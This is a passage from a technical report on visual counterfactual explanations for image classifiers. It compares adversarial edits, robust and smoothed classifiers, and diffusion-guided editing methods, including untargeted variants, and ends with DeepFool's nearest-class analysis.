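| Reduced ImageNet | 96.6% / 0.0% | 95.5% / 36.7% | 95.5% / 43.0% |

The loss is small for house numbers but about seven points for CIFAR-100 with RATIO.

### An untargeted search on lung scans

Robust classifiers also make untargeted edits easier to interpret, at least in the examples from a study of lung ultrasound. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Ultrasound Diagnosis of COVID-19*, trained two kinds of network, each with and without adversarial training, on 3,119 frames from 195 videos. The classes were COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy. To explain a prediction, they solve

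$$\delta_{\max} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y)$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss for the true class. When the prediction is correct, $y$ is also the predicted class, $c$, so the search lowers the confidence in $c$ and leaves the new class open. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis interpret the result as a pertinent negative. In two correctly diagnosed COVID-19 scans, the search added pocket-like shapes typical of pneumonia, and they conclude that the robust network had relied on the absence of these pockets.

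Unlike the Contrastive Explanations Method, this search can also darken pixels. In a third scan, it removed some pockets and merged others, which is hard to describe as adding a missing feature. "Missing features" is therefore an interpretation of the edit, since the formula doesn't restrict the search to adding features.

The interpretation also changes when the prediction is wrong. Maximising the loss pushes the image further from the true class, and Roberts and Tsiligkaridis interpret the changes as features that make the network more confident in its mistake. With three classes, that confidence needn't rise, because the image could move to the third class instead. They minimise the same loss to find what was missing for a correct diagnosis, which amounts to a targeted search for the true class.

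The ordinary networks produced diffuse edits, and the robust networks generally produced more concentrated ones. In at least one exception, a pneumonia scan, both kinds of network emphasised the pockets. The evidence is a few example images, and Roberts and Tsiligkaridis left feedback from radiologists for later work. They infer that the robust networks had learned more medically relevant features, but resistance to noise doesn't show that a network's features are medically relevant. They also point out that a network that resists large changes may miss small signs of disease.

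Adversarial training reduced accuracy for COVID-19 from 82.6% to 78.1% in one kind of network and from 86.0% to 81.5% in the other. It made little difference for pneumonia.

A hospital might therefore prefer to use the ordinary network for diagnosis and the robust one for explanations, but the explanations would then describe a different classifier from the one making the diagnoses. Two classifiers whose accuracies differ by seven points must disagree on at least 7% of the test images, and even when they agree, they may rely on different features. Using the robust classifier for both avoids this mismatch but lowers diagnostic accuracy.

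### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott and colleagues keep the original classifier and change the search. Their reasoning is that if the layers amplify an invisible change, its effects should be large in the intermediate features even though the pixels hardly differ. They therefore penalise changes in those features:

$$\bigl(M_c(x') - T\bigr)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \bigl\lVert C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \bigr\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2$$

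Here $C^{(l)}(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, and $M_c$ is the untargeted margin, so the search has no target class. Most tests used $T = -2$, so the search aims for an image where some other class leads $c$ by 2. The squared term also penalises a larger lead, unlike the hinge. The feature penalty had a weight of 10,000 and the pixel distance a weight of 1.

The edited images still look unchanged to a person, so Elliott and colleagues display the edit as a heatmap. They average the squared change over each pixel's three colour channels and usually blur the result. As they penalised more layers, the heatmap concentrated more on the object.

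They tested these heatmaps in four ways:

- For localisation, they drew a box around the largest highlighted region in each of 2,000 ImageNet photographs. An error means that the box overlapped too little with the true one.
- For deletion, they turned pixels grey in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's score. A low value means that the score fell quickly.
- For insertion, they restored pixels to a blurred image in the same order, so a high value is better.
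- In the pointing game, the most highlighted point should lie on the object.

The table includes Grad-CAM, a common method that makes a heatmap from the network's last feature maps.

| | Localisation error | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature penalty | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 81.2% |
| With the feature penalty | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 85.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 86.6% |
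| Best of the other methods | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 88.0% |

The penalty improved the edits on all four tests. Multiplying the heatmap by the classifier's gradient reduced the localisation error further, to 0.41. The lead over other methods is less certain, partly because Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalise using the first 1,000 photographs, which apparently belong to the 2,000 in the localisation test. The best amount of blur also depends on the test. The deletion score of 0.07 comes from an unblurred heatmap, which scores only 0.54 on insertion. With the widest blur they list, insertion rises to 0.63, but deletion worsens to 0.12.

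Even without the feature penalty, the heatmap had a lower localisation error than Grad-CAM. An ordinary adversarial edit therefore contains some information about where the object is, although a person would see no change in the edited photograph.

Even with the penalty, the search returns a poor counterfactual image. The heatmap shows users which region the edit changed, but not what would have to look different there. Elliott and colleagues conclude that both explanations for the noise are partly right. Their penalty limits amplification between layers, but many small pixel changes can still add up to a new label.

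### Taking the gradient from a smoother copy

A third approach keeps the original classifier for predictions but uses a second network to direct the search. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, train a copy, $\hat f$, to imitate the original, $f$, while keeping its gradients smooth. The training loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\hat f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x)\bigr) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{MixUp}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}}$$

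The first term measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's. The other three work as follows:

- MixUp blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. This encourages the copy's output to change evenly between the two images.
- Label smoothing replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one, such as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. This discourages very large logits.
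- Adversarial training makes the copy's predictions stable under small changes.

Zeid and Bender also replace the ReLU, a standard component whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, with Softplus and LeakyReLU. They claim this makes the gradient continuous everywhere. That is true of Softplus, but the slope of LeakyReLU still jumps, though by less.

The search follows the copy's gradient towards a target class. It changes the compressed representation that a pretrained image generator uses, which helps keep the result realistic. All the tasks have two classes.

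To compare gradients, Zeid and Bender used a classifier that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They also ran the edited images through a separate, smooth classifier, and counted an edit as adversarial if it changed the first classifier's prediction but not the second's. Two of the alternatives in the table, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, use the original network. SmoothGrad averages the network's gradient over several noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from an empty image to the real one.

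| Source of the gradient | Judge's prediction changed | Original's changes that the judge confirmed | Implied changes in the original's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 28% | 44.4% | 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 36% | 55.4% | 65% |
| SmoothGrad | 56% | 80.0% | 70% |
| Smooth copy | 72% | 86.7% | 83% |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, comes from dividing the first percentage by the second. This assumes that the original classifier's prediction changed whenever the judge's did. The results match whole numbers of images out of 100, which makes the assumption plausible. If it holds, the smooth copy's gradient also changed the original classifier's prediction more often than the original's own gradient did.

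Part of this advantage may come from the choice of judge, because Zeid and Bender trained the judge in much the same way as the smooth copy. An edit designed to change one smooth network's prediction is likely to change another's. This objection applies less to SmoothGrad, where the judge confirmed 80% of changes, because that method follows the original network's gradients. SmoothGrad also needs no second network. Combining it with integrated gradients, however, reduced the share of confirmed changes to 29.5%, lower than with the plain gradient.

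The judge rejected more than half of the plain gradient's changes even though the generator constrained the image, so a generator alone may not be enough to prevent adversarial edits.

One could also use a smooth copy without a target, by changing the image to lower the copy's confidence in $c$ until the original classifier changes its prediction. Zeid and Bender's results don't show how well this would work with many classes. Like a robust classifier, the copy may miss some of what the original relies on. If the original depends on a faint texture that the copy ignores, the search will probably not change that texture.

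### Failed explanation or true report

All these methods treat noise as a defect, but researchers disagree about whether it is one. Wachter and colleagues expected algorithms from research on adversarial attacks to make the search for counterfactuals efficient, and the two problems are closely linked. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive limits on how much their results can differ.

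Browne and Swift consider adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations formally the same. In their view, noise fails as an explanation because single pixels mean nothing to people. A loan applicant can understand a change in income, but being told that an image is a "building" because of how red one pixel is explains little. They reject the idea that adversarial images are impossible in the real world, since some still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed.

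Browne and Swift propose describing the change in terms of features inside the network. In an invented example, a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps has a value of 0.32, and the label would have been "car" if the value had been 0.87. This requires neurons with a clear meaning, which seem to be the exception. Browne and Swift mention a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars alike.

Freiesleben objects that some methods produce meaningful counterfactual images without any such concepts. He distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by requiring only adversarial examples to be misclassified. A perfect digit classifier would have no adversarial examples, but one could still look for the nearest 9 to a given 3. His definition of a counterfactual is untargeted, since it requires only the closest input with a different label. A noisy photograph that still shows a warplane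 but gets the label "wing" can therefore be both an adversarial example and a counterfactual, though these definitions don't settle whether to show it to a user.

Ilyas and colleagues, whose work Freiesleben summarises, argue that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the training data that help predict the class but that people don't use. If so, the noise accurately reflects what the network relies on, which is the argument for showing it. An explanation with pointed ears would be easier to understand but less faithful to a network that mostly used faint textures.

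Freiesleben also describes rival accounts, in which adversarial examples lie in regions that real images rarely or never reach. The noise would then show how the network behaves on unusual inputs, but little about why it labelled the original photograph as it did. Elliott and colleagues found that the noise tends to fall on the object, which suggests that it is not arbitrary. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a network could be most sensitive to changes around the object without using the same pattern to recognise it.

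Another of Freiesleben's arguments counts against large, visible edits. If an explanation changes more than necessary, a user may mistake the extra changes for causes. He imagines a loan explanation that also changes the applicant's gender, although gender had no effect on the decision. Similarly, a user who sees an edit that adds both pointed ears and new fur may think the fur mattered, even though the ears alone would have changed the label.

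The noise shows how fragile a prediction is, since an untargeted search finds the smallest change that alters it, but it reveals little about which visible features mattered. An edit from a robust classifier or a smooth copy is more useful for that, though it is only a hypothesis about the original network. One can test it by making the same visible change to other photographs and running the original network on them, much as Boreiko and colleagues did with the watermark from the apple pictures.

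## Editing with diffusion models, towards a class or away from one

A diffusion model offers another way to get visible changes from an ordinary classifier. It makes images by removing noise step by step. Adversarial perturbations look much like noise, so the model tends to remove them too, and the remaining changes are more likely to be visible.

### Adding noise and steering its removal

The edit starts from the original photograph. One adds noise to it up to a chosen step, then removes the noise again while the classifier influences the result. If $s$ counts the steps, the noisy image is

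$$x_s = \sqrt{a_s}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_s}\,n$$

where $n$ is random noise and $a_s$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a starting step and calculate the noisy image there.
2. Run the diffusion model, which predicts the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\Sigma$ of a slightly less noisy image.
3. Shift the mean using the classifier's gradient, and draw the next image at random around the shifted mean.
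4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.

With a target class $t$, the third step is

$$x_{s-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu(x_s) + \gamma\,\Sigma(x_s)\,\nabla \log p_t(x_s),\; \Sigma(x_s)\bigr)$$

This is classifier guidance, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Without the gradient, the model would simply return a realistic image that resembles the original.

The starting step determines how much of the original photograph is kept. A little noise hides only the fine texture, so the model generates new texture but keeps the layout. Near the last step, the noise hides almost everything, and the result may have nothing in common with the original.

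The guidance equation follows from Bayes' rule. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the diffusion model generates the image $x$ without guidance. Among images of class $t$, the probability of $x$ is then proportional to $q(x)\,p_t(x)$. The gradient of the logarithm of this product is the sum of a term from the diffusion model and a term from the classifier. A guidance strength $\gamma$ other than 1 changes the product to roughly $q(x)\,p_t(x)^\gamma$. These formulas describe images generated from pure noise. Starting from a partly noisy photograph also restricts the result to images that resemble the photograph.

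### Two ways to steer away from a class

An untargeted edit needs a replacement for $\log p_t$. The two forms below are original to this report, and their derivation uses only Bayes' rule and the untargeted losses $\log p_c$ and $-\log(1-p_c)$.

One can subtract the gradient of $\log p_c$ instead of adding that of $\log p_t$. The guidance then favours images in proportion to $q(x)\,p_c(x)^{-\gamma}$.

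Alternatively, one can treat "not $c$" as a class. The classifier gives it the probability $1-p_c$, so the guidance adds the gradient of $\log(1-p_c)$ and favours images in proportion to $q(x)\,(1-p_c(x))^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 1$, this amounts to sampling from the diffusion model's images that the classifier judges not to be of class $c$.

The table shows how much weight each form gives an image when the strength is 1.

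| Confidence in $c$ | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight when subtracting $\log p_c$ | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Weight when adding $\log(1-p_c)$ | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The weight $1/p_c$ grows without bound as the confidence falls. An image with a confidence of 0.01 gets ten times the weight of one with 0.10, although the prediction has usually changed by the time the confidence reaches 0.10. An odd-looking image can therefore be favoured simply because its $p_c$ is extremely low. The weight $1-p_c$ never exceeds 1, so reducing an already low confidence adds little, and the diffusion model has more influence over the rest of the edit.

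Like the losses they come from, the two forms steer any given image in the same direction and differ only in strength. Adding $\log(1-p_c)$ steers the image $p_c/(1-p_c)$ times as strongly as subtracting $\log p_c$. This ratio is 99 at a confidence of 0.99, 1 at 0.5, and 1/99 at 0.01.

This affects when the edit happens. The early steps of denoising settle the overall layout and the later ones settle the details. If the classifier is confident in $c$ at the start, subtracting $\log p_c$ has little effect while the layout can still change. Its effect is strongest near the end, when only fine texture can change and adversarial noise could return. Adding $\log(1-p_c)$ has most of its effect early. This bounded form therefore looks like the better choice, though only an experiment could confirm it.

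Like any loss that depends only on $p_c$, neither form guarantees that the label will change. A program could classify an estimate of the clean image at each step and turn off the guidance once another class has the highest probability.

Since $1-p_c$ is the sum of all the other classes' probabilities, the bounded form with a strength of 1 is a mixture of all the targeted edits. The parts of the photograph that survive the edit concentrate the mixture on fewer classes. For example, if the outline of a warplane is still recognisable, the result is more likely to be "airliner" than "teapot".

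With a thousand classes, however, almost every image is "not a warplane". A diffusion model starting from pure noise would nearly always produce such an image without any guidance. Even from a partly noisy photograph, denoising alone might change the label, for example by turning a distant aircraft into a bird. Such a change would reflect the diffusion model rather than the classifier. A targeted edit runs less of this risk, since denoising is unlikely to produce the chosen class by chance. Before trusting an untargeted result, one should therefore denoise the same noisy image several times without guidance. If the label often changes anyway, the edit should start with less noise.

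### Guidance away from a disease

*Mediffusion* (Kaleta, Skierś et al., 2024) applies guidance in both directions to chest X-rays. Its diffusion model and classifier share a single network, so the classifier's features also produce its explanations. The paper describes the guidance as going "either towards or against" a prediction but gives an equation only for "towards", so it is unclear whether guidance "against" a disease subtracts $\log p$ or adds $\log(1-p)$.

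To remove signs of a disease, they added noise up to step 300 and lowered the disease's score with a guidance strength of 500. To add a disease to a healthy scan, they used step 200 and a strength of 200. A separate classifier, CheXNet, scored the images before and after. These are the average scores for a network that had learned from labels on only 2% of the images:

| Disease | Removal: before | Removal: after | Adding: before | Adding: after |
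|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Pneumonia | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

Removing a disease changed the scores for the other diseases by only 0.05 to 0.14 on average. For most diseases, the pixels changed more inside the boxes doctors had drawn around the affected area than outside them. In a survey of seven doctors, changes in the signs of disease were more noticeable in these edits than in edits guided by a separately trained classifier.

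Guidance away from a class can thus remove features that matter to doctors and affect a second classifier's output. But CheXNet's scores don't measure how often the explained classifier's prediction changed. An X-ray can also show several diseases or none, so an edit away from pneumonia needn't lead to another disease. The task is therefore close to a two-class search between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and doesn't show how the method would behave if many classes could replace the original one.

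### A target in the loss

Classifier guidance originally relied on a classifier trained on noisy images. Most classifiers that need explaining were trained only on clean ones, so their gradients on noisy images are unreliable. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) addressed this problem and introduced DiME, the first method to make counterfactual images with a diffusion model.

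At every step, DiME completely denoises a copy of the current image and calculates the gradient on this clean copy. It divides the gradient by $\sqrt{a_s}$ and uses it to steer the noisy image. This avoids calculating gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps, which would take too much memory. DiME is still slow because every step includes a full denoising run. Starting from step 60, it runs the diffusion model about 1,800 times instead of 60.

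DiME's loss combines the classification loss for the target with a perceptual distance and a small penalty on pixel changes. The method tries weights of 8, 10 and 15 for the classification loss until one changes the prediction. In tests on photographs of faces, it succeeded on 97.6% of images for the attribute "smiling" and 98.9% for "young".

The target appears only in the classification loss, and Jeanneret and colleagues write the guidance equation for an arbitrary loss, so one can replace $-\log p_t$ with $-\log(1-p_c)$ and leave the rest of the program unchanged. This would make no difference on the face tasks, since each has only two classes.

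Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the approach to ImageNet's thousand classes. Their method, DVCE, replaces the nested denoising with an estimate from a single run. The diffusion model predicts the noise, $\hat n$, and subtracting it gives

$$\hat x = \frac{x_s - \sqrt{1-a_s}\,\hat n}{\sqrt{a_s}}$$

Even with the classifier's gradient computed on this estimate, edits guided by an ordinary classifier hardly changed the photograph, much like adversarial examples. A diffusion model does not reliably remove an adversarial perturbation if the guidance adds it again at every step.

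DVCE therefore also uses an adversarially robust classifier. It calculates the gradient of $\log p_t$ for each classifier and constructs a cone around the ordinary classifier's gradient. If the robust gradient lies inside the cone, DVCE follows it. Otherwise, it follows the direction on the cone's edge closest to the robust gradient. Suppose the gradients are 80° apart and the cone extends 30° from its centre. The edit then moves at 30° to the ordinary gradient and 50° to the robust one. A small move in this direction raises the ordinary classifier's $\log p_t$ at 87% of the maximum rate, because the cosine of 30° is 0.87.

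If $g$ is the resulting direction and $d$ the distance from the original, DVCE shifts the mean to

$$\mu + \Sigma\,\lVert\mu\rVert_2\left(C_1\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2} - C_2\frac{\nabla d}{\lVert\nabla d\rVert_2}\right)$$

Dividing each gradient by its length lets the same weights, $C_1$ and $C_2$, work for different images and classifiers. It would also make the two untargeted forms produce the same edit. The push would not weaken as the confidence in $c$ falls, so an untargeted version would need a separate stopping rule.

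DVCE uses the target class in the gradients of both the ordinary and the robust classifier, and one can replace it in both. But the target also keeps the two gradients directed at the same class. Without it, the ordinary classifier's gradient might point mainly towards "wing" and the robust classifier's towards "airliner", and the edit would blend the two. Even with a target, some of the visible features may come from the robust classifier rather than the one being explained.

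Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use the diffusion model as a filter instead. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the pixels, but it passes each image through the filter before the classifier. It solves

$$\min_{x'}\; -\log p_t\bigl(F(x')\bigr) + \lambda\,d(x', x)$$

where $F$ adds a little noise and removes it again. For the smaller face photographs, this took 5 of the diffusion model's 50 steps. A perturbation that disappears in the filter doesn't lower the loss, so the attack has to find changes that survive it.

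ACE then compares the filtered image with the original and marks the places where they differ most. A second stage restores the original everywhere else and uses the diffusion model to blend the edited parts into it. This prevents an edit that adds a smile, for example, from also changing the hairstyle.

On the smiling task, ACE had a better FID than DiME (1.27 versus 3.17). Jeanneret and colleagues report that every version of ACE succeeded at least 95% of the time, but a later comparison in *MaskDiME* lists 84.3% for the version that penalises Euclidean distance. The success rate is therefore less certain than the improvement in realism.

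As in DiME, the target class appears only in the loss, so one could replace $-\log p_t$ with an untargeted loss without changing the filter or the second stage. Because the filter adds little noise, it is less likely to change the label by itself than an edit that starts halfway to pure noise.

### A target in the prompt

The target is harder to remove from methods that also use it outside the loss. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions. It treats the whole generation process as a single function, rather than steering each denoising step, and optimises the function's inputs: the initial noise and a numerical encoding of the text, with a separate encoding for every step.

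The optimisation needs a good starting point, which DiG-IN finds as follows:

1. Another model writes a caption for the photograph, such as "an image of a dog at the beach".
2. DiG-IN finds inputs with which Stable Diffusion reproduces the photograph from this caption.
3. It replaces the original class name with the target's, giving "an image of a cat at the beach", and generates a new image with a similar structure.
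4. It optimises the inputs to raise the classifier's confidence in the target while keeping the image close to the original.

Stable Diffusion therefore produces the first cat before the classifier has any influence. Augustin and colleagues note that this image often gets low confidence from the classifier and changes more than necessary, so they add the fourth step.

In the DVCE paper, which shares two authors with DiG-IN, Augustin and colleagues argued that information about the class should ideally come only from the classifier. They criticised an earlier method for using a generative model that takes the class as an input, because this might bias the explanation, so they used a diffusion model without class labels. The same objection applies to DiG-IN's prompt. If the edited animal has whiskers, the classifier may have required them, or Stable Diffusion may have added them because the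 caption mentioned a cat.

An untargeted version could use a different loss, but the caption would still need a noun. Keeping "dog" would pull the image back towards the original class. "An image of an animal at the beach" would leave more classes open, but someone would have to choose the broader word, and it would exclude every class that isn't an animal. Naming the runner-up class would make the search targeted again.

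### A target in the training

CounterFlow goes further by including the target class in the generative network's training. Sevellec and colleagues train the network to move an image gradually from one class to another without passing through noise. They draw two classes at random and pair each image from the first with a similar image from the second. The network takes both classes as additional inputs and learns the direction from the first image to the second. A second loss, $-\log p_t$, trains it to increase the classifier's probability $p_t$ for the target class.

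On CIFAR-10, all the edited images reached their target. Training without the second loss reduced the share to 68.9%, and training without the two class inputs reduced it to 8.6%, with the images barely changed. Sevellec and colleagues explain that a network without the class inputs can learn only the average movement over all pairs, which gives no information about a particular change.

This doesn't rule out an untargeted network of the same kind. The test removed both the original class and the target class as inputs, and the pairs still came from randomly chosen classes. It also counted an image as a success only if it reached the class drawn for it. A fairer test would keep the original class as an input and pair each training image with the most similar image from any other class. That would require new training, whereas DiME or ACE needs only a different loss.

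With the existing network, a user with no target in mind can let the program draw one at random. The result is still a targeted edit, and a random class is usually not the nearest. For CIFAR-10, one could instead try all nine other classes and keep the closest result. Each attempt needs little computation, since CounterFlow takes 40 steps and uses about 900 times less per image than FastDiME, a faster version of DiME. ImageNet would require 999 attempts per image, and the network would first have to learn 999,000 ordered pairs of classes.

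In most of the published examples, the label changes early on the path, and the remaining steps make the new object more convincing. Stopping at the first change would therefore give an image closer to the original and accept whichever class appeared first, though the chosen target would still determine the direction of the path.

### Keeping the edit in one region

Whatever its target, a diffusion edit tends to change parts of the photograph that have nothing to do with the prediction, because the noise covers the whole photograph and the model has to reconstruct all of it. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method had turned into a bulbul, another bird. The edit changed the head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so it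 is impossible to tell from this image which changes mattered.

RCSB allows changes only inside a region chosen beforehand. It fills the region using a model related to diffusion models and trained to complete images with missing parts. The classifier's gradient steers the result towards the target class. The rest of the image stays free of noise throughout, so the classifier gets more reliable input than it would from a photograph covered in noise.

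Getting a useful gradient still took several adjustments. Sobieski and colleagues tested these on about 2,000 images, adding one at a time:

| Adjustment | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 46.4 |
| Calculate the gradient on an estimate of the clean image | 27.5 |
| Smooth the gradient from step to step | 23.1 |
| Scale all gradients by the length of the first | 20.2 |
| Start from a partly noisy original instead of an empty region | 16.1 |

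The largest improvement came from the clean estimate, which supports DiME's original reason for denoising before calculating the gradient.

Enlarging the region from 20% to 30% of the image raised the success rate for changes between "zebra" and "sorrel" (a chestnut horse) from 97.4% to 99.7%, but worsened the FID from 9.5 to 13.0.

If an edit confined to the jay's head changes the prediction, the cause must lie in the head, but this doesn't show that the classifier relied mainly on the head before the edit. Sobieski and colleagues also edited irregular regions chosen without regard to the image, each covering 10% to 20% of it. These edits still changed the prediction to the target class in 87.6% of the zebra and sorrel images and in about 97% for each of two pairs of cat classes. In another example, changing either a cat's paws or its snout was enough for the classifier to label it a tiger.

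*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lets the region change during the edit. At each step, it calculates the gradient of the target's classification loss with respect to the estimated clean image. It keeps the pixels with the largest gradients, typically the top 5% or 10%, and slightly enlarges the area they cover. Outside this area, it inserts the original photograph with the appropriate amount of noise. A smaller mask, usually containing half of the selected pixels, limits changes to the clean estimate in the same way.

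MaskDiME uses the one-step estimate instead of DiME's nested denoising, which makes it more than 30 times as fast. The masks make up for the loss of quality, as a test on the smiling task shows:

| Version | FID | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-step estimate, no mask | 95.76 | 55.2% |
| The same with guidance eight times as strong | 15.94 | 100% |
| Fixed mask | 4.21 | 99.7% |
| Mask updated at every step | 0.71 | 100% |

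The masks improved the images but not the success rate, which was already 100% without them. FID exaggerates this improvement when the edited images are compared with the original photographs, because most pixels outside the mask are identical. In that comparison, the score is more than three quarters lower than DiME's. When the comparison uses different photographs, it is about a third lower, at 3.29 compared with 4.89.

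The usual ImageNet tests use three pairs of similar animals and change each animal into the other in its pair. Guo and colleagues collected the following results, partly from earlier papers. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the FID.

| Method | Sorrel and zebra | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0% / 222.9 | 0% / 322.8 | 0% / 268.2 |
| ACE, Euclidean distance | 81% / 67.7 | 97% / 107.3 | 95% / 74.1 |
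| DVCE | 57.8% / 33.1 | 98.5% / 46.6 | 99.0% / 46.9 |
| RCSB | 94.7% / 8.0 | 100% / 23.0 | 100% / 17.2 |
| MaskDiME | 99.7% / 32.5 | 100% / 36.2 | 100% / 37.4 |

RCSB and MaskDiME changed the prediction most reliably, and RCSB had the best FID throughout. Guo and colleagues warn that noisy gradients on datasets with many classes may misplace MaskDiME's masks.

All these edits had a target class. ACE counts an image as a success only if it reaches that class, so the success rate for the same images would be at least as high in an untargeted test.

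### Choosing the region without a target

Several of these methods already choose the region without using the target. RCSB's automatic version calculates how much each pixel contributed to the predicted class, adds up the contributions within small squares, and keeps the highest-scoring squares. Another version gives the name of the original class to a program that outlines the named object. ACE chooses the region by comparing the edited image with the original, so it needs no class at this stage.

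MaskDiME's mask depends on the target, but it can be calculated from the gradient of $\log p_c$ instead. Only the order of the pixels matters, so $\log p_c$, $\log(1-p_c)$ and the log-odds would all select the same pixels, because their gradients are proportional. The logit margin could select different ones, because it includes only the strongest rival class. For very confident predictions, the program should again calculate the gradient from the logits to avoid rounding errors.

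The untargeted mask may also move more. Suppose "wing" is the strongest rival at first and the mask covers the nose of the aircraft, but then "airliner" becomes the strongest and the mask moves to the tail. MaskDiME restores the original image outside the current mask, so it would undo the changes to the nose. Keeping the mask fixed for several steps would reduce this problem, but a fixed mask gave less realistic faces in Guo and colleagues' test.

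If the edited region covers the whole aircraft, an untargeted edit can succeed by filling it with sky, whereas an edit towards "airliner" has to put another aircraft there. Filling the region with sky is no more informative than removing the aircraft. This is less likely to happen if the region is smaller, or if the edit starts from a partly noisy version of the original rather than an empty region.

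## Which class the image ends in

An untargeted edit may replace the warplane with sky or with another aircraft, depending on which classes lie close to the original image and how the search moves among them.

### The nearest of all the targets

The smallest untargeted change equals the smallest of the targeted changes, $d_t$, because every image that the classifier doesn't label $c$ must have some other label, $t$:

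$$\min_{C(x') \neq c} d(x, x') \;=\; \min_{t \neq c}\; \min_{C(x') = t} d(x, x')$$

This holds for any classifier and any distance, provided that both searches may make the same edits and require the same confidence.

The equation doesn't identify the class with the smallest $d_t$. That class isn't always the runner-up, even for a very simple classifier.

### When the third-ranked class is closer

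Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the answer for a classifier whose logits are linear in the pixels. The Euclidean distance at which class $t$ draws level with $c$ is

$$\frac{z_c - z_t}{\lVert w_t - w_c \rVert_2}$$

where $w_k$ is again the gradient of logit $z_k$ with respect to the pixels. The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a change to the image can close it. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 4 for warplane, with these two rivals:

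| Rival | Logit | Gap | Norm of the weight difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Airliner | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

"Wing" is the runner-up because its gap is smaller, but "airliner" is closer because its gap closes twice as fast.

For some targets, the formula gives too small a distance, because $t$ may have to outscore a third class as well as $c$. This can't happen with the nearest class. At a distance of 1.5, "wing" still scores below "warplane", since it needs a distance of 2 to equal it, so the image is classified as "airliner".

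The nearest class also depends on the distance measure. If the distance is the largest change to any pixel value, the denominator becomes the $L_1$ norm of the weight difference. Suppose the difference for "wing" is 0.1 for each of 100 pixel values, while the difference for "airliner" is 2 for a single value. The $L_2$ norms are still 1 and 2, but the $L_1$ norms are 10 and 2. The distances become 0.2 and 1.5, so "wing" is now the nearest class.

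### How a gradient search can miss it

Suppose the classifier has only two pixel values. Raising the first by one unit adds 1 to the wing logit, and raising the second by one unit adds 2 to the airliner logit. Nothing else changes, so the Euclidean distances are again 2 and 1.5. If a search takes very small gradient steps and stops when another class catches up with "warplane", the result depends on the loss:

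| Search | Change to the first value | Change to the second value | Destination | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 1.5 | airliner | 1.5 |
| Gradient of $\log p_c$ | 1.04 | 1.5 | airliner | 1.82 |
| Gradient of the logit margin | 2 | 0 | wing | 2 |

The margin involves only the strongest rival, so this search never changes the second value. Adding a squared distance penalty wouldn't help, because its gradient is zero for a value that hasn't moved. The search with $\log p_c$ raises both rivals at once. It finds the nearest class, but a user would also see an unnecessary change to the first pixel value.

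Fixing the target makes the problem easier for a linear classifier. *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2026) proves that the sum of $-\log p_t$ and a squared Euclidean distance has exactly one minimum, so a search can't get stuck in another. The paper's algorithm finds this minimum in a few milliseconds to about a second. The untargeted loss $\log p_c$ is concave, so adding a distance can produce several minima, for example one near each rival class. For a linear classifier, the reliable way to solve the untargeted problem is therefore to solve the targeted problem for every rival class. With a thousand classes and a second for each, this takes about 17 minutes, and longer if one has to try several weights for the distance.

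DeepFool approximates the network as linear near the current image. At each step, it applies the distance formula to every class except $c$ and moves the image to the nearest boundary. It then recalculates the gradients and repeats until the label changes, usually within three steps. The nearest class can change from one step to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the method doesn't guarantee the smallest change to the image.

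Carlini and Wagner compared DeepFool with their own targeted attack. These are the average Euclidean distances:

| Dataset | Targeted, closest class | Targeted, random class | Targeted, hardest class | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
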